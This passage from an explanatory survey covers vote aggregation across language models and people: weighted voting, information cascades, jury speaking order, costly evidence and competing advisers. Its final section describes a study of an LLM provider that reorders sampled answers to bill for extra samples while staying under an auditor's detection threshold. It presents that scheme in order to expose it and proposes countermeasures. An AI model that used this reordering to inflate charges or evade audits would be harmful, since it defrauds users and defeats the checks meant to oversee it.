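Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, avoid the need for known answers by using the correlations between the models' answers instead. One of their methods, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), counts the votes for each answer and subtracts the number it would expect if the other models had answered differently. Another, OW-L, estimates each model's accuracy x from how often the models agree, then gives its vote the weight

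w = ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)),

where K is the number of options. With two options, this is the usual log-odds weight, which assumes independent errors. Shared errors can distort it, because models that repeat each other's mistakes agree often and therefore look more accurate than they are.

In tests with four models, the gains over a plain majority were small:

| Dataset | Majority | ISP | OW-L | Best single model |
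|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two replies is better) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gain was larger on MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option. OW-L was right on 24.8% of these and the plain majority vote on 17.2%. Calculating the weights took a few seconds of processor time, but the user first had to collect every model's answers to a large set of questions.

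Kohli's results also suggest that weighting votes can recover only a small part of what a panel loses to correlated errors. Weighting the nine models by accuracy or by estimated error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when the weights were set using the right answers.

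## When voters see earlier votes or have their own aims

The predictors discussed so far give the same answer whether the user asks them together or in turn, but people and companies may not. A juror who hears earlier votes may follow them, a committee member may decide that studying the evidence isn't worth the effort, and a company that charges for each answer profits from a longer poll. Asking in turn can therefore change the votes as well as how many are collected.

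### How a cascade starts

Suppose the 11 voters in the running example vote aloud, one after another. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer with probability 0.7, and votes for the answer that looks more likely given this evidence and the earlier votes. The first voter follows their own evidence. If the second voter's evidence conflicts with the first vote, the two answers are equally likely, and we assume the second voter also follows their own evidence.

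Now suppose that the first two vote "yes" and the third voter's evidence points to "no". Each "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7/3, and the third voter's evidence multiplies them by 3/7. The odds of "yes" are therefore

(7/3) · (7/3) · (3/7) = 7/3,

or 70%, so the third voter votes "yes". A third voter with evidence for "yes" would have done the same, so this vote reveals nothing. The fourth voter knows no more than the third did and also votes "yes", as does everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade. Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

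The result is the same as under a margin rule that stops at a lead of two, except that all 11 people still vote. The group is right 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% in a secret vote. That is about as accurate as five independent voters, who would be right 83.7% of the time. Adding more voters helps almost not at all if they hear one another. With 101 voters, accuracy is 84.5%, compared with over 99.99% in a secret vote. If voters toss a coin whenever the odds are even, accuracy falls to 75%.

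A user who doesn't know that the voters saw earlier votes will trust such a poll too much. A 6–0 vote among independent voters is right 99.4% of the time. In a cascade, the vote is 6–0 whenever the first two voters agree, and it is right only 84.5% of the time. A later voter can still break the cascade, but only with evidence that is more than 84.5% reliable and so outweighs the first two votes.

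Casual copying also reduces accuracy. Suppose that 47 people decide in random order and are right 70% of the time when they decide alone. At each turn, a person decides alone with probability 0.3. Otherwise they pick someone at random and copy that person's vote, or wait for another turn if that person hasn't voted yet. About 24 people end up deciding alone, but the majority vote is only as accurate as it would be with about 13 independent voters. A few early mistakes can decide the result because people copy the earliest voters most, both directly and by copying others who copied them.

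Private voting prevents both problems, and a sequential vote can be private too, because only the user needs to see the count.

### The best speaking order for a jury

Some courts vote aloud in order of seniority. Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, mention that the ancient Sanhedrin began with its junior members, while the US Supreme Court begins with its senior ones. The order affects only how much compute the vote uses when passive predictors decide by majority rule, but it also affects the verdict when jurors listen to one another.

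Take three jurors with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and either 0.75 or 0.8. Each votes for the answer that looks more likely at the time, and the majority decides:

| Speaking order | Best juror has 0.75 | Best juror has 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best juror first | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Best juror second | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Weakest, middle, best | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Middle, weakest, best | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If the best juror votes first, the other two copy that vote, even when their combined evidence against it is stronger. If the best juror votes last, the other two may already have decided the verdict. Having the best juror vote second avoids both problems. The first two votes then reveal both jurors' evidence, and if those votes differ, the third juror can weigh all three pieces of evidence and cast the deciding vote. Alpern and Chen prove that only this position always leads to the verdict that someone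 with all the evidence would choose.

Their main model also lets evidence vary in strength. Each juror receives a number between −1 and 1. Its sign indicates which answer the evidence favors, and its size indicates how strongly. A juror of ability a, between 0 and 1, receives the right sign with probability 1/2 + a/4, so even a juror of ability 1 is right only 75% of the time when judging alone. Votes now reveal the direction of a juror's evidence but not its strength. For any three abilities, the best order is the juror of middle ability first, then the most able, then the least able.

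Alpern and Chen prove that secret voting is more accurate when jurors are sufficiently similar in ability, and that open voting, in which jurors hear earlier votes, is more accurate when they are sufficiently different. Three jurors of ability 1 are right 84.4% of the time if they vote in secret and 82.7% if they vote aloud. With one juror of ability 1 and two of ability 0, who can only guess, the secret vote is right 62.5% of the time because the two guessers can outvote the able juror. If they vote aloud in the best order, the last juror follows the able one, and accuracy rises to 75%.

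For juries of five and seven, their simulations favour starting with the juror of median ability, moving up to the ablest, and then going from just below the median down to the least able. They have not proved that this order is optimal. If jurors also reveal how strong their evidence is, the ablest should speak first, because the others no longer have to guess that strength from the vote.

### Voters who want the group to be right

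These jurors are experts who protect their reputations, so each wants their own vote to be right. Committee members may care more about whether the group decides correctly, which would give them a reason to resist a cascade.

The third voter in the earlier example has heard two "yes" votes but has evidence for "no". With 11 voters, this vote changes the result only if the other ten split 5–5. If those ten all follow their own evidence, a 5–5 split means their evidence cancels out, and the third voter's evidence makes "no" 70% likely. A voter who cares only about the group's decision should therefore vote "no", even though "yes" looks more likely at the time.

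Dekel and Piccione (2000) prove a general version of this argument in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no voter can gain by departing alone. If a simultaneous vote has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, and that strategy depends on private evidence, then the same strategies are also an equilibrium when people vote in any order and hear the earlier votes.

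The theorem requires two options and interchangeable voters, whose preferences and evidence follow the same pattern. It also requires that no piece of evidence rules out any value of the options. If some voters are better informed than others, the theorem's conclusion can fail, because a later voter learns from who voted "yes" as well as from how many did. It can also fail with three or more options, because a vote can then decide the outcome in several ways, and earlier votes help show which is likely.

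The theorem shows that voting in turn does not necessarily cause a cascade or improve the decision. Voting in turn can also have additional equilibria, so the two procedures are not equivalent. Fey (1996) and Wit (1997) found one in which voters follow their own evidence until one option leads by two votes, after which every later voter chooses the leader. In the running example, the group could therefore be right 92.2% or 84.3% of the time, depending on which equilibrium its members expect one another to follow.

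Additional equilibria can also be better than any simultaneous vote. In an example by Dekel and Piccione, three voters decide by majority on a proposal that is worth adopting only if all three have favourable evidence. The first voter votes "no" if their evidence is favourable and "yes" if it isn't. After a "yes", the other two both vote "no". After a "no", they follow their own evidence. The proposal then passes exactly when it should. This requires the other two to know that the first voter's vote is reversed, but a second example, with three grades of evidence, works without such a code. If the first voter votes "no", the others learn that the first voter's evidence is very bad, and they reject the proposal whatever their own evidence.

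If a proposal needs unanimous support, the order of voting does not affect the equilibria in which it can pass, even if the voters differ. A vote changes the outcome only if everyone else votes "yes", and a voter who has heard only "yes" votes learns nothing new about that case.

The theorem is compatible with curtailment, because the votes that curtailment skips cannot affect the result. The argument about a 5–5 split does not apply to the margin rule, because that rule does not fix the number of voters, and a vote can affect how long the poll lasts as well as its result.

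### Voters who must pay for evidence

In the cases above, voters already have their evidence. Suppose instead that a committee member has to study a case to be right 70% of the time, and otherwise can only guess. In a simultaneous vote of 11, the member's vote matters if the other ten split 5–5, which happens with probability

C(10, 5) · 0.7⁵ · 0.3⁵ = 10.3%.

In that case, studying raises the chance of a right decision from 50% to 70%. Overall, it raises the group's accuracy by 0.103 × 0.2, or 2.1 percentage points. If a right decision is worth 100 units to each member, a selfish member will study only if the burden of studying is less than 2.1 units. The whole group would gain 22.6 units, but ten-elevenths of that would go to the other members. With 101 members, a vote would matter about once in 77,000 decisions, so almost any effort would seem wasted.

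This is the free-rider problem, and adding members makes it worse. *Information Acquisition in Committees* describes work by Cai in which the best committee size is finite when members gather their own evidence.

Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, look for the procedure that is best for such a group after subtracting the cost of gathering evidence, assuming that all members want the same outcome. The best of all possible procedures asks one randomly chosen member at a time to gather evidence and report it, without telling them their position in the sequence or what others have reported. Members who expect the others to gather evidence and report it honestly have no reason to do otherwise.

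Curtailment in the running example shows why both features help. The poll asks 8.33 of the 11 members on average, so each member has a 76% chance of being asked. A member whose vote would break a 5–5 split is always asked, because neither side can reach six votes without that member. Being asked therefore raises a member's chance of casting the deciding vote from 10.3% to 13.6% (0.103/0.757). The highest cost a member will bear rises from 2.1 to 2.7 units.

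This gain would disappear if members could see the count. At 5–0, the next member's vote matters only if the five members after them all vote the other way, which has a probability of 0.5%, so studying the case is worth only 0.1 units to that member. At 5–5, it is worth 20 units. Members who don't know the count have to act on the average value of studying, so the high value in close polls also motivates them to study in polls that are nearly decided.

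Gershkov and Szentes also work out when to stop polling, at first under the condition that the group always takes the decision its evidence favours. The poll should stop when the group's confidence exceeds a threshold that falls with each report. For example, a committee might need a lead of four to stop early, but only a lead of two after many reports. By contrast, Wald's threshold stays constant when predictors are passive and in unlimited supply.

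The condition does no harm if each member's evidence is weak enough. But if evidence is easy enough to gather, the group can do better by committing to decisions that sometimes go against the evidence. Li and Suen (2009) describe one such commitment in *Decision-making in Committees*. A committee that leans towards a merger can agree in advance to reject it unless the evidence for it is very strong. This gives members more reason to look for evidence and improves decisions overall, but the committee will sometimes have to reject a merger that everyone would prefer to accept after seeing the evidence.

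The best procedure may be hard to use in practice, because members must not learn from one another how far the poll has progressed. According to *Information Acquisition in Committees*, a 2004 version of the analysis covered only cases in which the two options look equally good before anyone gathers evidence.

Telling later voters that earlier answers left the result open can also be useful. *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2012) considers software agents that each have to pay to compute their own input to a shared calculation. If the agents with low costs have answered and the result is still open, the remaining agents are more likely to affect it, perhaps enough to justify their higher costs.

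### Advisers who compete for a job

Advisers may care more about what they earn from a decision than about the decision itself. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) models a client who asks several advisers to recommend one of two actions, then hires one of them for a fixed fee to carry out his recommendation. The client has some evidence of her own. Each adviser can pay for evidence or guess, and the client can't tell which he did.

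As in the committee, the best procedure is for the client to ask advisers one at a time and tell them nothing about earlier recommendations. She stops as soon as the remaining advisers could no longer change her mind, which is curtailment with her own evidence counted as an extra vote.

Suppose a client can consult two advisers, and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. If she asks both advisers at once, they will pay for evidence only if it costs at most 4.0% of the fee. If she asks them in turn without telling them the order, the limit rises to 5.6%. This is because an adviser she asks knows he is probably the first, and the first adviser gets the job immediately if he agrees with her evidence.

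If the second adviser knew his position, he would not study the question. He would know that the first adviser had contradicted the client's evidence, so his own recommendation would decide the matter, and he would have a 75% chance of getting the job whatever he recommended. The last member of a committee has the opposite incentive, because having the deciding vote is the best reason to study. Hiding the order helps in both cases. It keeps committee members from knowing when their votes hardly matter, and it keeps the second adviser from knowing that either recommendation gives him the same chance of getting the job.

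Competition can also tempt advisers to lie. Suppose one adviser recommends the first action, three recommend the second, and the last adviser's recommendation will decide which action the client takes. The last adviser has a 50% chance of getting the job if she joins the single adviser, and a 25% chance if she joins the three. Such cases are rare enough that an adviser still does best by being honest, provided the client and the advisers agree on how reliable her evidence is.

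An overconfident client can remove this incentive. Suppose three advisers each have evidence that is right 60% of the time. If the client thinks her own evidence is right 70% of the time but the advisers think it is right 53% of the time or less, no procedure can ensure both honest advice and the decision she would make with all the evidence, however easy that evidence is to get. Shen proves that asking enough more advisers solves the problem, because each then has less chance of deciding the result.

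### A provider that charges per sample

A company that sells answers from a language model has a financial interest in how long the poll runs. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, study a provider that samples the model, applies a stopping rule and charges for every sample. The provider announces the rule in advance and shows the user all the answers in order, so the user can check that it did not keep sampling after the rule required it to stop.

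A dishonest provider can pass this check by changing the order of the answers:

1. When the rule first requires a stop, generate one more answer.
2. If the new answer matches the last one, discard it and send the user the earlier list.
3. Otherwise, insert the new answer just before the last one, provided the rule would not have required a stop there.
4. Generate more answers until the rule again requires a stop, then repeat from the first step.

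The Beta rule with a threshold of 95%, for example, stops at 4–0 or 6–1. Suppose that the first four answers are all A and the provider's extra answer is B. If the provider reports A, A, A, B, A, the score is 4–1 and the rule allows polling to continue. If the next two answers are A, the poll ends at 6–1, and the user pays for seven answers instead of four. The model did produce all seven answers, and each looks necessary in the reported order.

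The closer the two leading answers are, the more the provider can add, because every extra vote for the runner-up requires at least one more for the leader. For two possible answers with shares p₁ and p₂, and an honest poll that ends at a lead of d + 1, Qiu and colleagues prove that the average number of extra answers is at least

[p₁p₂(p₁ᵈ − p₂ᵈ) − d(p₁ − p₂)p₂ᵈ⁺¹] / [(p₁ − p₂)(p₁ᵈ⁺² − p₂ᵈ⁺²)].

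After an honest 4–0 vote, this comes to 0.85 extra answers if the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and 1.56 if they are 0.6 and 0.4.

They then simulated the scheme with the Beta rule, drawing from 128 stored answers per question for two ordinary models and 32 for a reasoning model. The table gives the average number of extra answers per question, followed by the number that one question in ten reached or exceeded:

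| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 13.5; 5 | 6.0; 0 | 3.1; 3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 101.0; 63 | 82.0; 56 | 69.6; 40 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.8; 17 | 18.2; 7 | 1.0; 0 |

On GSM8K and GPQA, the provider could not add any extra answers to at least half of the questions. On AIME, the median was three to five extra answers per question. The averages are much higher because the provider could add hundreds or thousands of answers to a few questions with nearly tied answers. The simulation allowed up to 5,000 extra answers per question, far more than most users would accept. An ordinary cap, such as 40 samples per poll, would limit the overcharge, so the likely loss would be lower than these averages.

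The figures account for an auditor who knows the scheme. For a given list of answers, the auditor counts the honest polls the provider could have extended to produce it, including the list itself, and multiplies that count by the share of the last answer. This gives the likelihood ratio of cheating to honest sampling. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 10, an honest provider triggers a false alarm at most 10% of the time.

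In the example with seven answers, there are two possible honest polls: A, A, A, A and the full list. With a share of 0.7 for A, the ratio is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, well below the alarm threshold of 10. A dishonest provider can calculate the same ratio and stop adding answers before the ratio reaches that threshold. Changing the permitted false-alarm rate made little difference to how much the provider could add.

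Qiu and colleagues suggest combining evidence from many questions, because repeated cheating leaves a clearer pattern than one manipulated list. Auditors could also test whether the answers come in a random order. This more general test would cover other ways of rearranging the answers but would detect this particular scheme less reliably. For models with public weights, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could verify that the provider ran the sampling as promised. These methods are harder to apply to proprietary models, whose weights are secret.

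A user can also request one answer at a time and decide when to stop. The provider then cannot insert a new answer before those it has already delivered, but the user has to wait for each reply. Buying a fixed number of parallel answers also prevents this form of overcharging, because their order doesn't affect the bill.
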